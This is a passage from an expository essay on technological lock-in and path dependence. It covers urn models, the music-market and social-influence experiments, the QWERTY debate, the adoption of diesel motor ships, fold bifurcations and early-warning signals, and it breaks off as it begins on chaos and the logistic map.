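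Liebowitz and Margolis also distinguish cases by what people knew when they chose. If nobody had the information in the payoff table, people may regret choosing A, but they made no avoidable mistake. Liebowitz and Margolis call this second-degree path dependence. In third-degree path dependence, someone knew of a feasible and better alternative, but the market still did not adopt it. They regard only this as a market failure. Arthur's definition of inefficiency doesn't require that anyone could have done better, so an outcome in his model can be inefficient without being a market failure in their sense.

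### Relaxing the assumptions

In Arthur's model, adopters never switch technologies once they have chosen one. Cantner and Vannuccini (2016), in *Innovation and Lock-in*, describe a model by Loch and Huberman in which users reconsider their choice at intervals, and the whole market can jump from an old technology to a new one. The market still has more than one stable state, but it doesn't have to stay in the same one permanently.

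Arthur's adopters also look only at past adoption, but people choosing a standard care about who will adopt it later. Arthur expected such concern about future adoption to make monopoly more likely in most cases, because a belief about which technology will win can be self-fulfilling, "even if founded on very little". Liebowitz and Margolis argue that foresight prevents the bad outcome. If adopters know the payoffs and know that there will be more than 30 of them, all choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody could gain by switching alone. But if people choose without seeing one another's decisions, all choosing A is also a Nash equilibrium, since a lone adopter of B would get about 4 instead of more than 10. Foresight therefore makes the better outcome possible, but whether it happens depends on what people expect of each other.

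Foresight creates another difficulty if early adopters never share in the later gains, because everyone would rather adopt last. Arthur avoids this by assuming that people have to choose when their equipment wears out. Liebowitz and Margolis suggest that a technology's owner could pay people to adopt first and recover the money from later adopters. They reinterpret Arthur's example as firms choosing between two cities, each with a single landowner. They calculate that if 100 firms are expected, the landowner in city A could profitably spend up to 1,450 on attracting them and the landowner in city B up to 2,090, so B's landowner can outbid A's.

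This is a good objection when someone owns the technology, knows what it will be worth and can charge later users. Lock-in can still happen when a technology has a sponsor, but it is then more likely to favour the better technology. Arthur assumed that both technologies were open to everyone, so nobody in his model has a reason to pay the early adopters of B.

The assumption that returns grow without limit matters more for monopoly itself. Arthur notes that if returns level off, adopters may go back to following their own tastes, and the technologies can share the market. Suppose the barriers are at 60 and each technology stops improving after 1,000 adopters. Lock-in then has to happen before both have matured, and it does so in only about a third of runs. In the rest, the market ends up evenly split.

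Returns can also grow without limit and still be too weak to produce a monopoly. If the benefit of popularity rises with the logarithm of the number of adopters, A's advantage depends on the ratio n_A/n_B rather than on the difference. With a preference gap of 0.6 and a weight of 1 on the logarithm, S-types switch to A only when A has about 65 per cent of the market. A fair random walk may reach that share among the first few dozen adopters but is very unlikely to reach it later. Arthur's general condition for monopoly is that the barriers must not widen much faster than √n.

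Cantner and Vannuccini quote a more general result by Bassanini and Dosi, that unbounded increasing returns are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a technological monopoly. Whether a monopoly emerges depends on how returns grow compared with how much adopters differ. Bassanini and Dosi find that if adopters differ enough, the technologies can share the market even under unbounded returns. Arthur's simplest model has only two types of adopter, and both choose the leading technology once its lead is large enough. He thought that a continuous range of tastes would change the mechanism little, although monopoly would then depend on further conditions.

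Arthur gives cotton spinning as an example of lasting differences between adopters. The ring frame worked well only with a narrow range of cotton grades, while the less efficient mule could handle a wider range. Manufacturers had access to different qualities of raw cotton, and the two machines shared the market until the 1920s.

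## Whether early luck locks technologies in: experiments, adoption data and history

### One history, two explanations

Suppose the first two adopters in a new market choose red and the third chooses blue. In a Pólya urn that starts with one ball of each colour, this sequence has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12.

Now suppose that adopters ignore one another, and that red simply has a fixed quality q, the probability that any one adopter prefers it. We don't know q, so we treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For a given q the sequence has probability q²(1 − q), and the average over all values of q is

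∫₀¹ q²(1 − q) dq = 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12

The two models also give every other sequence the same probability, as Franchini notes, so no one can tell luck from merit even with a complete record of one market. After two reds, for example, both models give red a 3/4 chance of getting the next adopter. In the urn, the first two adoptions make red more attractive, while in the other model they are only evidence that red was good from the start.

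Comparing two markets can show whether luck or quality decides adoption. Suppose the same two technologies compete in two countries that don't affect each other. If luck decides, the first adopters in the two countries make the same choice half the time. If a shared quality decides, both choose red with probability ∫₀¹ q² dq = 1/3 and both choose blue with probability 1/3, so they agree two times out of three. In the long run, the technologies' shares in the two countries are identical if quality decides and unrelated if luck does. Social scientists generally observe only one of the many histories that could have followed from the same start, as Castaldi and Dosi remark, but experimenters can create several.

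### The artificial music market

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. An independent group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The other participants were split among eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world. The study measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group, so "quality" meant how much this population liked the song without seeing what others had downloaded.

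They ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in random positions in a grid. The second time, participants in the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top.

In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, and the second experiment produced more inequality than the first. Salganik and colleagues measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's market share between pairs of worlds. This was larger than the difference between random halves of the independent group, and larger again in the second experiment. Quality can't explain why the worlds differed, since they all had the same songs and the same kind of participants. Quality still mattered, because the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but a song in between could end up almost anywhere.

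The second experiment made popularity more visible and also put popular songs at the top of the page. Some of the extra inequality may therefore come from people not scrolling down, rather than from people trusting the crowd.

A world can still become predictable once it is under way. Ormerod and Glass (2009), in *Predictability in an unpredictable artificial cultural market*, derived a rule for identifying the eventual winner early in a run, and it worked fairly well on similar data they had not used to construct it. We would expect this from an urn with increasing returns, because chance has most of its effect in the early draws.

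In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) then tested whether a false reputation would last, using 12,207 participants. After a start-up period, they inverted the rankings in two worlds, giving the most popular song the rank and download count of the least popular, the second those of the 47th, and so on. The inversion weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity, and they report that it also reduced total downloads.

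### Whether a false lead corrects itself

The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, examined what happened to the inverted songs over time. The inversion swapped 24 pairs of songs, and in 20 of them it favoured the song that people liked less when choosing independently. In all 20, the better-liked song regained ground. Among the later half of participants, the song that had been moved from first place to last got more downloads than the song that had taken its place, by 75 to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other. The experiment ended before the correction was complete.

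Van de Rijt also split the downloads in the original music market into earlier and later halves and compared each half with the independent group's ranking. In the first experiment, the average rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.78. People choosing on quality alone would have produced about 0.83 in the earlier half and 0.79 in the later one. In the second experiment, the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.66, compared with quality-only benchmarks of 0.83 and 0.75, and in one of the eight worlds it fell. Van de Rijt considers the correction nearly complete in both experiments. That seems right for the first, but in the second, where the page layout favoured popular songs, about a third of the original gap from the benchmark remained.

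He tests for lock-in by comparing the urn function with the diagonal. A weaker option can keep a majority only if, at some share above one half, the next person chooses it with a probability at least equal to that share. In his example, 15 per cent of people would choose the weaker option if left alone, but 95 per cent of the early ones chose it by accident. If people compromise halfway between their own taste and the crowd, 55 per cent of the next group choose it. That is still a majority, but it lowers the option's overall share, so the group after that sees a smaller majority.

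The compromise rule corresponds to the urn function f(x) = (0.15 + x)/2, a straight line with slope 1/2. The weaker option's share approaches 15 per cent, and the gap shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the total number of choices. The weaker option therefore loses its majority once n has grown about fivefold. This takes longer if the line is steeper, and at a slope of 1 it never happens.

Van de Rijt collected measurements of this response from earlier experiments. In the urn-guessing experiment, the wrong urn's lead came from earlier participants' real guesses. In the other experiments, the researchers gave one option an artificial lead. The options were equally good in the petition, crowdfunding and wine experiments, but the leading option was wrong in the line-matching and urn-guessing experiments.

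| Experiment | Share the option appeared to have | Share of people who then chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the length of lines (Asch), everyone else wrong | 100% | 37% |
| The same, with one person giving the right answer | 87.5% | 9% |
| Guessing which urn a ball came from | 90% | 77% |
| The same, with a smaller lead | 64% | 57% |
| Signing a petition | 99% | 52% |
| Funding a project on Kickstarter | 100% | 89% |
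| The same, with a smaller lead | 80% | 66% |
| Rating two identical wines | 100% | 66% |

Every response is below the diagonal. For the rows at 100 per cent, this by itself is weak evidence against lock-in, because no response there can be above the diagonal. The market in which adopters follow a majority of three 90 per cent of the time also has a response of 90 per cent at a share of 100 per cent, yet it locks in at a share of 85 per cent. Asch's result is much stronger evidence, because if only 37 per cent choose the wrong line when everyone else does, and people are no more likely to choose it when fewer others do, the wrong answer can never keep a majority.

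In the urn-guessing experiment, a line through the two data points has a slope of about 0.77 and meets the diagonal at about one third, which implies that wrong guesses eventually become a minority. But the slope is close enough to 1 that the number of guesses would have to grow about 200-fold for the share of wrong guesses to fall from 90 per cent to below one half. The trials had 20 or 40 participants, too few to show the full correction.

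Van de Rijt therefore ran a longer experiment, with 5,068 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They made seven choices, each between two options, on subjects including wallpapers, song fragments, candidates for office and environmental proposals. Among people who had no information about popularity, the weaker option in each pair got 31 to 41 per cent of choices. Another group saw running totals that started with invented choices, about 93 per cent of them for the weaker option (for example, 120 to 9).

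Among people shown false totals, the first 100 chose the weaker option about half the time, but the better option eventually took the lead in all seven cases. Over the whole experiment, the weaker options got between 34 and 43 per cent of this group's choices, only slightly more than without the false totals. As the weaker option's displayed share rose from 50 to about 80 per cent, the probability of choosing it rose from roughly 37 to 50 per cent, a slope of about 0.4.

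Restricting what people could choose had a larger effect. In a further group, each person could choose only from the options that two randomly selected predecessors had picked. If both had picked the same one, the computer recorded that choice automatically. Suppose that people who see both options choose the weaker one with probability c. Its urn function is then x² + 2x(1 − x)c, and

f(x) − x = (2c − 1) × x(1 − x)

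The weaker option therefore gains share if c is above one half and loses share if it is below. In two of the seven cases, the candidates and the environmental proposals, 54 and 55 per cent chose the weaker option, and van de Rijt reports that it locked in. In the other five, c was below one half, but the weaker option would still have kept its lead for a very long time. For modern art, where 35 per cent chose the weaker picture, the number of choices would have had to grow more than 4,000-fold before that picture lost its majority. Shops that don't stock the less popular product may preserve an accidental lead far more effectively than customers who imitate one another.

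### A jump at the halfway mark

In other experiments, weaker options did stay ahead. In *The marginal majority effect*, Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2024) tried to explain why the results differed by estimating urn functions for 57 questions from three experiments. One was van de Rijt's. In another, Americans saw whether more Democrats or more Republicans supported a statement before giving their own opinion. The third used 30 puzzles and trivia questions, each given to at least ten separate worlds of 100 people.

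For many questions the curve was fairly flat but jumped at one half. People cared which option was ahead and much less about how far ahead it was. Gelastopoulos and colleagues call the size of the jump M. They call the difference in appeal d, so d is 0.2 if people split 60 to 40 when both options are equally popular. When the weaker option is just ahead, the next person chooses it with probability

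1/2 + (M − d)/2

If M is larger than d, this is more than one half, so a narrow lead for the weaker option tends to grow. In 27 of the 28 cases where M was larger than d, the weaker option finished ahead in at least one world, compared with only 5 of the other 29 cases. In van de Rijt's experiment, the questions with large jumps happened to have large differences in appeal, which may be why he found no lock-in.

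A jump is an infinitely steep slope at a single point, so it allows outcomes that smoother curves don't. If a logistic curve represents a 60 to 40 difference in appeal, its slope at the even split must reach about 1.4 before the weaker option can win, and the winner then takes almost the whole market. With a jump in an otherwise flat curve, the weaker option can stay at, say, 55 per cent indefinitely.

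The 27 out of 28 probably overstates the support for the theory, because "at least one world" is an easy test to pass when there are ten or more worlds of 100 people. If nobody influenced anybody and 45 per cent of people preferred the weaker option, that option would still finish ahead by chance in one world in seven or eight, and in at least one of ten worlds about three times in four. This happens most on questions with a small d, which are also the questions where M is most likely to exceed d. Gelastopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that some of these majorities might have disappeared in longer trials. The final shares fit the theory more closely, since they lie near the points where the estimated curves cross the diagonal from above, as the convergence theorem for urns predicts.

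None of this settles what happens with technologies. Van de Rijt chose experiments where popularity conveys information but does not make an option more useful, and he expects lock-in to be easier when popularity does make an option more useful. Even then, lock-in isn't automatic. Gelastopoulos and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment by Hossain and Morgan in which people readily moved to a better platform once it became available, despite the benefits of staying with everyone else.

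### Fitting an urn to motor ships

Records of real adoption usually give one share per year, with no independent group and no repeated worlds. *Dynamic increasing returns and innovation diffusion* (Dosi, Moneta and Stepanova, 2019) tests whether an urn model can at least reproduce the path that such records follow. New technologies typically spread along an S-shaped logistic curve, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again as the market fills up. Earlier work on urns was mostly about where shares end up and covered little of how they get there.

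The 2017 working-paper version describes their data, which are the shares of motor ships in the merchant fleets of Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Norway and Spain as diesel replaced steam. The first diesel-powered ships appeared in 1903, but diesel ships carried only a quarter of the world's sea trade in 1939. Motor ships took between 8 years (in Finland) and 18 years (in Norway) to go from 25 to 50 per cent of a national fleet.

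The model adds scrapping to the majority-of-three urn, with owners more likely to scrap a ship of the less common type. Ships last 30 years, so each year the model replaces about 3 per cent of the initial fleet, then adds or removes enough ships to match the actual fleet size. Motor and steam start with equal chances of being chosen for a new ship. The fleet begins almost entirely steam-powered, so its composition lags behind that of new orders.

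When Dosi and colleagues simulated a general version of the urn with equal starting shares and averaged the runs that one technology won, they got a roughly logistic curve. They also attribute part of the difference in speed between countries to fleet size. Norway's fleet was 22 times as large as Belgium's, and it took 18 years to go from 25 to 50 per cent, while Belgium's took 10. In the model, a larger fleet takes longer because random fluctuations have to push the share off the even split first, and they are proportionally smaller in a larger fleet.

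So an urn model can generate the right kind of curve with plausible rates of scrapping, but this doesn't show that an urn process produced the actual curve. Motor ships had obvious advantages. According to a 1925 magazine article that Dosi and colleagues quote, an average motor ship burned 15 tons of fuel a day, compared with 30 for an oil-burning steamer, and could carry 20 per cent more cargo. Owners who wanted those advantages but kept their old steamers until they wore out would also have produced a slow transition.

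The model's assumption that steam and diesel started with equal chances in each country is another problem. If that were true and the countries were independent, motor ships would have had a 1 in 32 chance of passing steam in all five. The countries presumably weren't independent, since shipowners could buy the same engines and watch the same competitors. But five wins out of five look more like merit than luck, and in a model that gives steam an even chance they can only be a coincidence. Dosi and colleagues chose equal chances because they had no data on what the first buyers preferred, and they note that the model could start from other odds.

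### QWERTY

The most famous historical case is the typewriter keyboard, which Paul David presented in 1985 as an example of a market locked into an inferior standard. In Castaldi and Dosi's summary, QWERTY appeared in 1868 and more efficient layouts came later, but they could not displace it because typists' skills matched the machines already installed. Typists learned the layout that most offices had, so offices kept buying machines with that layout.

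According to Cantner and Vannuccini, David thought three things made such a position hard to contest: increasing returns, parts of a system that only work together, and investments that are difficult to reverse. With keyboards, the important investment is the years a typist spends learning QWERTY, which can't be sold the way an old typewriter can.

David claims that early events fixed the QWERTY layout and that it is worse than an available alternative. The second claim depends largely on the keyboard that August Dvorak patented in 1936. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s as showing that retraining typists on Dvorak's keyboard paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

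Liebowitz and Margolis disputed this evidence in 1990, arguing that the Navy tests were badly designed and that Dvorak himself had probably been involved in them. They also cited a 1956 test for the US General Services Administration that found no advantage in retraining. Their economic objection doesn't depend on the quality of either test. An employer could retrain its typists without the rest of the market agreeing to switch, and would have kept the benefit. If retraining really recovered its cost in ten days, some employer should have done it.

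Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first, early events select the outcome but leave nobody worse off, as with the side of the road people drive on. QWERTY belongs here if Dvorak's layout is no better. If Dvorak's is better, the choice of QWERTY in the nineteenth century was still at most second-degree, because the alternative didn't exist yet and the mistake couldn't have been avoided. Only the later failure to switch could be third-degree, and then only if switching was worth the cost of retraining. Liebowitz and Margolis make a strong case that David had not shown that it was. They don't show that QWERTY would have won again from a different start, and a first-degree outcome can be just as locked in as a third-degree one.

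In 2013 Neil Kay challenged the role of luck in QWERTY's success. Early typewriters jammed when neighbouring typebars, the metal arms that carry the letters, rose in quick succession, and QWERTY keeps many common pairs of letters apart. Kay calculated that a random arrangement would be very unlikely to do this as well, and concluded that QWERTY would win again if history were rerun.

This is an attempt to solve the identification problem by measuring quality directly. It is good evidence that the designers were solving a real problem, but it isn't enough to support the conclusion about rerunning history. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to arrange 26 letters, so even if only one arrangement in a billion avoided jams as well as QWERTY, there would be more than 10¹⁷ others that did. Merit could explain why a layout that avoided jams this well won, while chance determined which one.

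The advantage that Kay identified also can't explain why people still use QWERTY. It disappeared decades ago, since computers and phones have no typebars to jam. This supports David's claim that skills and equipment can keep a standard in use, whether or not Dvorak's keyboard is any faster.

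## How lock-in ends in urn and threshold models

Steam once dominated merchant shipping as completely as QWERTY dominates keyboards, but it was eventually replaced. An urn model with a fixed rule almost never produces such a reversal in a large market. Models of how lock-in ends therefore change the rule, add new technologies, or add another force that selects among technologies.

### Escape by luck

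If red has 90 of the first 100 adopters, the next 80 must all choose blue to bring red's share down to one half. If red has 9,000 of the first 10,000, the next 8,000 must all choose blue.

In the urn model where each adopter asks three earlier ones and follows the majority nine times out of ten, a 90 per cent share for red leaves the next adopter with about a 12 per cent chance of choosing blue. That chance rises to 50 per cent as red's share falls to half, but the chance of 80 blue choices in a row is still only about 10⁻⁴².

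The run doesn't have to be unbroken, so the true chance of escape is higher. Large-deviation theory, which Franchini reviews for urns, estimates it by giving every possible history a cost. If a fraction v of new adopters choose red during some stretch, while the urn function gives a probability f, each adopter in that stretch adds

v ln(v/f) + (1 − v) ln[(1 − v)/(1 − f)]

to the cost. A history with total cost C has a probability of roughly e^(−C), and the cheapest history that reaches an even split dominates the total. In this urn the cheapest escape starts with about 45 per cent of new adopters choosing red, instead of the expected 88 per cent. Its probability is around 10⁻¹⁹ when there are 100 adopters. The cost is proportional to the number of existing adopters, so with 10,000 the probability is around 10⁻¹⁹⁰⁰.

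Franchini and Balzan (2022), in *Large Deviations Theory of Increasing Returns*, simulated a similar urn, in which customers followed the majority seven times out of eight, until there were 16,384 customers. In some runs that started from two customers, red ended well ahead even though neither of the two had bought it. Runs that started from about 1,260 customers stayed close to a single path determined by the starting share.

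They also found that, for a market starting from a few customers, the probability of finishing between the two stable shares falls as a power of market size, much more slowly than exponentially. Markets finish there when they stay near an even split for a long time and one technology pulls ahead late. A mature market split 60 to 40 is therefore much more likely to have been undecided until recently than to have escaped from a lock-in.

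Lock-in is easier to escape when the same people choose repeatedly, because past choices don't accumulate. Zeppini, Frenken and Kupers (2014), in *Thresholds Models of Technological Transitions*, give an example in which a new technology is worth adopting once 60 per cent of other people use it. They describe a model by Kandori and colleagues in which people occasionally pick the other technology at random. Eventually enough people do so at once to move everyone to the new technology, and later back again, though the population spends more time with the better one. The wait can be very long. If each person deviates 5 per cent of the time, at least six people in a group of ten do so together in about three rounds per million, and at least 12 in a group of 20 in about two rounds per 100 billion.

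### When a stable share disappears

Lock-in can also end because adopters' payoffs change. Zeppini and colleagues adapt Arthur's model to a population of N people who all use an old technology when a better one arrives. Everyone has the same tastes. The old technology is worth a and the new one b, and each fellow user adds r to either. If n people have switched, the others follow once b + rn exceeds a + r(N − n), which rearranges to

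n > N/2 − (b − a)/(2r)

With 1,000 people and r = 0.01, a new technology that is better by 2 needs 400 people to switch first. One that is better by 6 needs 200, and one that is better by 10 needs nobody.

The state in which everyone uses the old technology is a stable fixed point, and the critical number is an unstable one. As the new technology improves, the two points move closer together. When its advantage reaches 10, they merge and disappear, which is called a fold bifurcation.

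Once everyone has switched, the new technology's advantage can fall back to 2, or even to zero, without anyone switching back. The old technology would need an advantage of 10 to win people back. This is hysteresis, which Cantner and Vannuccini, following an earlier author, define as the "permanent effects of a temporary stimulus".

Zeppini (2011), in *Behavioural models of technological change*, uses a smoother version in which people choose again every period and sometimes pick the option with the lower payoff. If A's share was x in the last period, its share in the next is

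f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(β[λ + ρ(1 − 2x)]))

Here λ is B's advantage in profitability, ρ is the strength of increasing returns, and β measures how consistently people choose the higher payoff. The market can have two stable states only if βρ is greater than 2.

Suppose that β = 4 and ρ = 1, and that A dominates while B gradually improves. A has 98 per cent of the market when the technologies are equally profitable (λ = 0), 94 per cent when λ reaches 0.2, and 85 per cent at the fold, where λ = 0.266. Beyond the fold, the state with A in the lead no longer exists, and A's share falls to less than 1 per cent. It recovers only if λ drops below −0.266. A's high share therefore gives little indication of how close the market is to the fold.

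In an urn, the share includes everyone who has ever adopted, so it can't jump like this. After a fold, a market with 9,000 red adopters out of 10,000 still needs at least 8,000 more adoptions to reach an even split. But a long shift towards blue, which would have been extremely unlikely before the fold, is now the expected result.

Zeppini gives Unix as an example of a dominant technology losing its position. Linux entered the TOP500 list of supercomputers in 1999 and overtook Unix there about five years later. This speed is consistent with a fold, but a better or cheaper product can also spread this fast without one.

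Governments can try to cause a fold. In *A discrete choice model of transitions to sustainable technologies* (Zeppini, 2015), a pollution tax can trigger a sudden move to clean technology, but only with a large policy effort, and it may produce repeated cycles instead. In Zeppini's earlier work, such cycles arise when policy responds directly to market shares. A model of green-car adoption in *Heterogeneity and Increasing Returns May Drive Socio-Economic Transitions* (2007) also has hysteresis, which supports Arthur's advice to subsidize a technology early.

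Small differences between people can also create or remove a stable state. Zeppini and colleagues describe Mark Granovetter's example of 100 people, each of whom adopts once a certain number of others have. If these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the first person's adoption triggers the second's, and eventually everyone adopts. If the second person's threshold is 2 instead of 1, adoption stops after one person. This change raises the average threshold by only 0.01, so a survey of average attitudes would not distinguish the two populations.

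A technology can also fail to spread because potential buyers never hear of it. In a simulation by Zeppini and colleagues, 10,000 people live on a grid and learn about a product only from neighbours who have bought it. Ten people get it free at the start. At a price of 0.6, 40 per cent of people would be willing to buy, but hardly anyone does, because unwilling neighbours block the spread of information. Below a critical price of about 0.41, almost everyone hears of it. A modest price cut that crosses this threshold can therefore end an older technology's dominance without any change in preferences.

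### Slower recovery as a warning sign

Near a fold, a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances, which is called critical slowing down. In Zeppini's model, the fraction of a small disturbance that remains after one period is the slope of f at the stable share, 2βρx(1 − x). The slope reaches 1 at the fold, where small disturbances no longer die away at a steady rate.

With β = 4 and ρ = 1, the approach to the fold looks like this:

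| B's advantage, λ | A's share | Disturbance left after one period | Periods to recover by 75 per cent | Variance relative to that of the shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 17% | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 94% | 47% | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 0.25 | 90% | 71% | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| 0.265 | 87% | 91% | 15 | 5.9 |

The third column also gives the lag-1 autocorrelation, which is the correlation between the share's deviations in successive periods. If a fraction a of a deviation remains after each period, the variance of the share is the variance of the shocks divided by 1 − a². Researchers can estimate the autocorrelation and the share's variance from a time series without knowing β, ρ or λ.

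Boulton, Buxton and Lenton (2025), in *Early opportunity signals of a tipping point*, looked for these signs in the British market for second-hand electric cars. They used daily views of advertisements on the website Auto Trader from 2018 to July 2023. They took the share of views going to electric cars as the system's state, and the possible tipping point was a switch from a market dominated by petrol and diesel cars to one dominated by electric cars.

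Five events caused sharp increases in interest: two government announcements about banning new petrol cars, a fuel shortage, and two jumps in fuel prices. Boulton and colleagues measured how long the share took to fall three-quarters of the way back. The recovery time increased with each event after the second, and was more than six times as long in June 2022 as in November 2020. They also removed the long-term trend and calculated autocorrelation and variance over a moving two-year window. Both rose significantly, and still rose when they changed the window length and the amount of smoothing.

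The recovery times are weak evidence because the disturbances differed. The first two were news announcements, which people may stop thinking about after a few days, while the later three were a shortage and price rises, which can affect drivers for weeks. Interest could have taken longer to subside for that reason alone. Boulton and colleagues say they cannot assess the significance of a trend over five events.

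The same spikes affect the other two indicators. The theory assumes small random shocks that are unrelated from day to day, and Boulton and colleagues acknowledge that the shocks in their data don't fit this assumption. Variance may also have grown because electric cars started from a tiny share of views, which left little room for fluctuation at first. The significance test compares the data with randomly shuffled versions that have no correlation from one day to the next, so it is easier to pass than a test against a market where that correlation is constant.

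Boulton and colleagues also report an apparent tipping point in December 2022 among cars priced between £10,000 and £20,000. But they measured views of advertisements, not purchases, and in 2023 electric cars still received only 7 per cent of all enquiries on the site, up from 3.5 per cent in 2022. In 2026, more than three years after the apparent tipping point, dealers were still describing the market as at a tipping point, according to Broker News' *Used electric car market at tipping point* (2026). One dealer said that the market had grown by 32 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, after 45 per cent in the previous 12 months, and partly credited higher fuel prices. An ordinary S-shaped curve with no fold would also produce growth at this rate in its early stages.

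In an urn, recovery also takes more adoptions as the market grows, even if the urn function never changes. Tests for critical slowing down should therefore use current choices, as Boulton and colleagues did, rather than the installed base. The warning appears only if the market approaches the fold gradually, so it may not appear before a sudden tax or an unexpected invention.

### New colours

In the urns described so far, every technology is available from the start. In 2014 Francesca Tria, Vittorio Loreto, Vito Servedio and Steven Strogatz proposed an urn with triggering, in which one novelty makes others possible. After each draw, the ball goes back with ρ extra balls of the same colour. If that colour has never come up before, ν + 1 balls of entirely new colours go in as well. Here ρ represents reinforcement and ν represents novelty.

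Suppose that D different colours have come up after t draws. Ignoring the balls present at the start, the urn contains ρt + (ν + 1)D balls. Of these, νD have colours that have never come up, since each new colour uses up one such ball and adds ν + 1. The chance that the next draw produces a new colour is therefore

νD / [ρt + (ν + 1)D]

When ν is less than ρ, D becomes small compared with t, and the chance is approximately (ν/ρ) × D/t, so D grows in proportion to t^(ν/ρ). With ρ = 4 and ν = 2, for example, 100 times as many draws produce only 10 times as many colours. When ν equals ρ, D grows as t/ln t, and when ν is greater than ρ, it grows in proportion to t.

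New colours displace established ones in this urn only if novelty (ν) is at least as strong as reinforcement (ρ). If ν is less than ρ, new colours keep appearing forever, but they account for a shrinking fraction of the balls added. An established colour loses some share early on and then settles at a positive level. If ν equals ρ, the established colour's share shrinks towards zero as 1/ln t. If ν is greater than ρ, it shrinks faster, in proportion to t^(ρ/ν − 1).

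The Hoppe-Pólya urn, which Fred Hoppe introduced in 1984 to model genetic mutation, has a much weaker source of novelty. It starts with one black ball. Drawing a coloured ball adds another of its colour, as in Pólya's urn, and drawing the black ball adds a ball of a new colour. After n draws there are n coloured balls and still one black ball, so the chance of a new colour is 1/(n + 1), and the number of colours grows only as the logarithm of n. *The arrival of the new*, by Marengo and Zeppini, reports a simulation of 7,000 draws in which about ten colours appeared and one of them had more than half the balls.

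After 7,000 draws, new colours have almost no chance of becoming common. We can treat the black ball and all colours that appear later as one group, and the older colours as another. Each draw adds one coloured ball to the group it came from, so the two groups form a Pólya urn that starts with 1 ball against 7,000. All later inventions together therefore end up with an average share of 1 in 7,001.

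Marengo and Zeppini make the rate of innovation depend on the success of earlier innovations. Each new colour gets a random fitness value, and if this is at least as high as the average fitness of the existing colours, another black ball goes into the urn. In their simulations, bursts of innovation alternate with periods of competition among a stable set of colours, and successful newcomers sometimes overtake established colours.

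These takeovers should become rarer as the market grows, at least when fitness affects only the arrival of new colours. If half of all new colours succeed, the number of black balls grows roughly as the square root of the number of draws, too slowly to drive an established colour's share to zero. Established shares decline only slowly even when every new colour adds a black ball, which Marengo and Zeppini use as a benchmark. They also simulate a version in which fitness affects adoption, so a newcomer can win by being better. That is closer to how diesel replaced steam, although they chose the fitness distributions for illustration and did not estimate them from any industry.

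### A further selection mechanism

Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009), in *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories*, argue that lock-in arises when two selection mechanisms, the market and the technology, reinforce each other, and that a third mechanism can disrupt it. The third could be political decisions or the strategies of large buyers. Airlines, for example, buy from both Airbus and Boeing to keep either from becoming a monopolist, and may accept a worse or more expensive aircraft to do so.

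To show how a stable relationship can break down, they use two linked quantities:

dx₁/dt = −ax₁ + D(x₁ − x₂) + S

dx₂/dt = −ax₂ + D(x₂ − x₁) + S

Each quantity is produced at rate S and decays at rate a, and D measures the link between them. The two are in equilibrium when both equal S/a. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that any difference between them grows at rate 2D − a, so this equilibrium becomes unstable once D exceeds a/2. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff interpret D as the diffusion of a technology, so D increases as a locked-in technology spreads, which may eventually destroy the conditions for lock-in.

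The mathematics gives this argument little support. Diffusion normally moves material from where there is more to where there is less, so the link in the first equation would be D(x₂ − x₁). With that sign, differences shrink at rate a + 2D and the equal state is always stable. The instability comes from assuming that the link makes the larger quantity larger. The third selection mechanism is not a variable in either equation. The result also describes a balance breaking down, which resembles the start of lock-in more than its end. The difference grows without limit in these equations, so they can't be used to predict where the market would settle.

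Dolfsma and Leydesdorff also return to the simulation of Arthur's model in which lock-in ended once the losing technology's natural supporters stopped caring about its popularity. They compare this to Sega's decision to make its Saturn console incompatible with games for the earlier and very successful Genesis. Sega later stopped making consoles, so the comparison is not encouraging for a firm trying to break a competitor's lock-in.

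An urn can express their main idea more clearly. Suppose that a fraction q of purchases deliberately goes to whichever product has fewer users, while all other buyers follow the majority of three earlier ones. When red is ahead, its urn function is

f(x) = (1 − q)(3x² − 2x³)

Red can keep its lead only if this curve meets the diagonal above one half, which requires (1 − q)(3x − 2x²) = 1. The largest value of 3x − 2x² is 9/8, at a share of 75 per cent, so the equation has no solution if q is greater than 1/9. Once buyers direct more than about 11 per cent of purchases to the smaller product, the locked-in state disappears in a fold and the market moves towards an even split.

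This urn also has hysteresis. At q = 5 per cent, a market that starts with red far ahead stays at about 94 per cent red. If buyers raise q above 1/9 until the market is even and then return it to 5 per cent, the market stays even unless one product by chance passes 56 per cent. If buyers stop supporting the smaller product altogether, the even split becomes unstable again.

Barely crossing the fold helps little in practice, because the curve still runs close to the diagonal and red's share falls slowly. At q = 15 per cent, total adoption has to grow about 9,000-fold for red's share to fall from 90 to 50 per cent, compared with about 12-fold at q = 30 per cent. If total adoption doubles every year, the fall takes about 13 years in the first case and three and a half years in the second.

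## How chaos works and how it differs from path dependence

A chaotic system can change direction abruptly while its rule and surroundings stay the same, whereas a locked-in urn rarely changes direction unless its rule changes or new technologies arrive. Chaotic systems and young urns are both hard to predict, but for different reasons and at different times.

### The logistic map

The standard example of chaos is the logistic map, a rule that turns a number x between 0 and 1 into the next one:

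next x = r × x × (1 − x)

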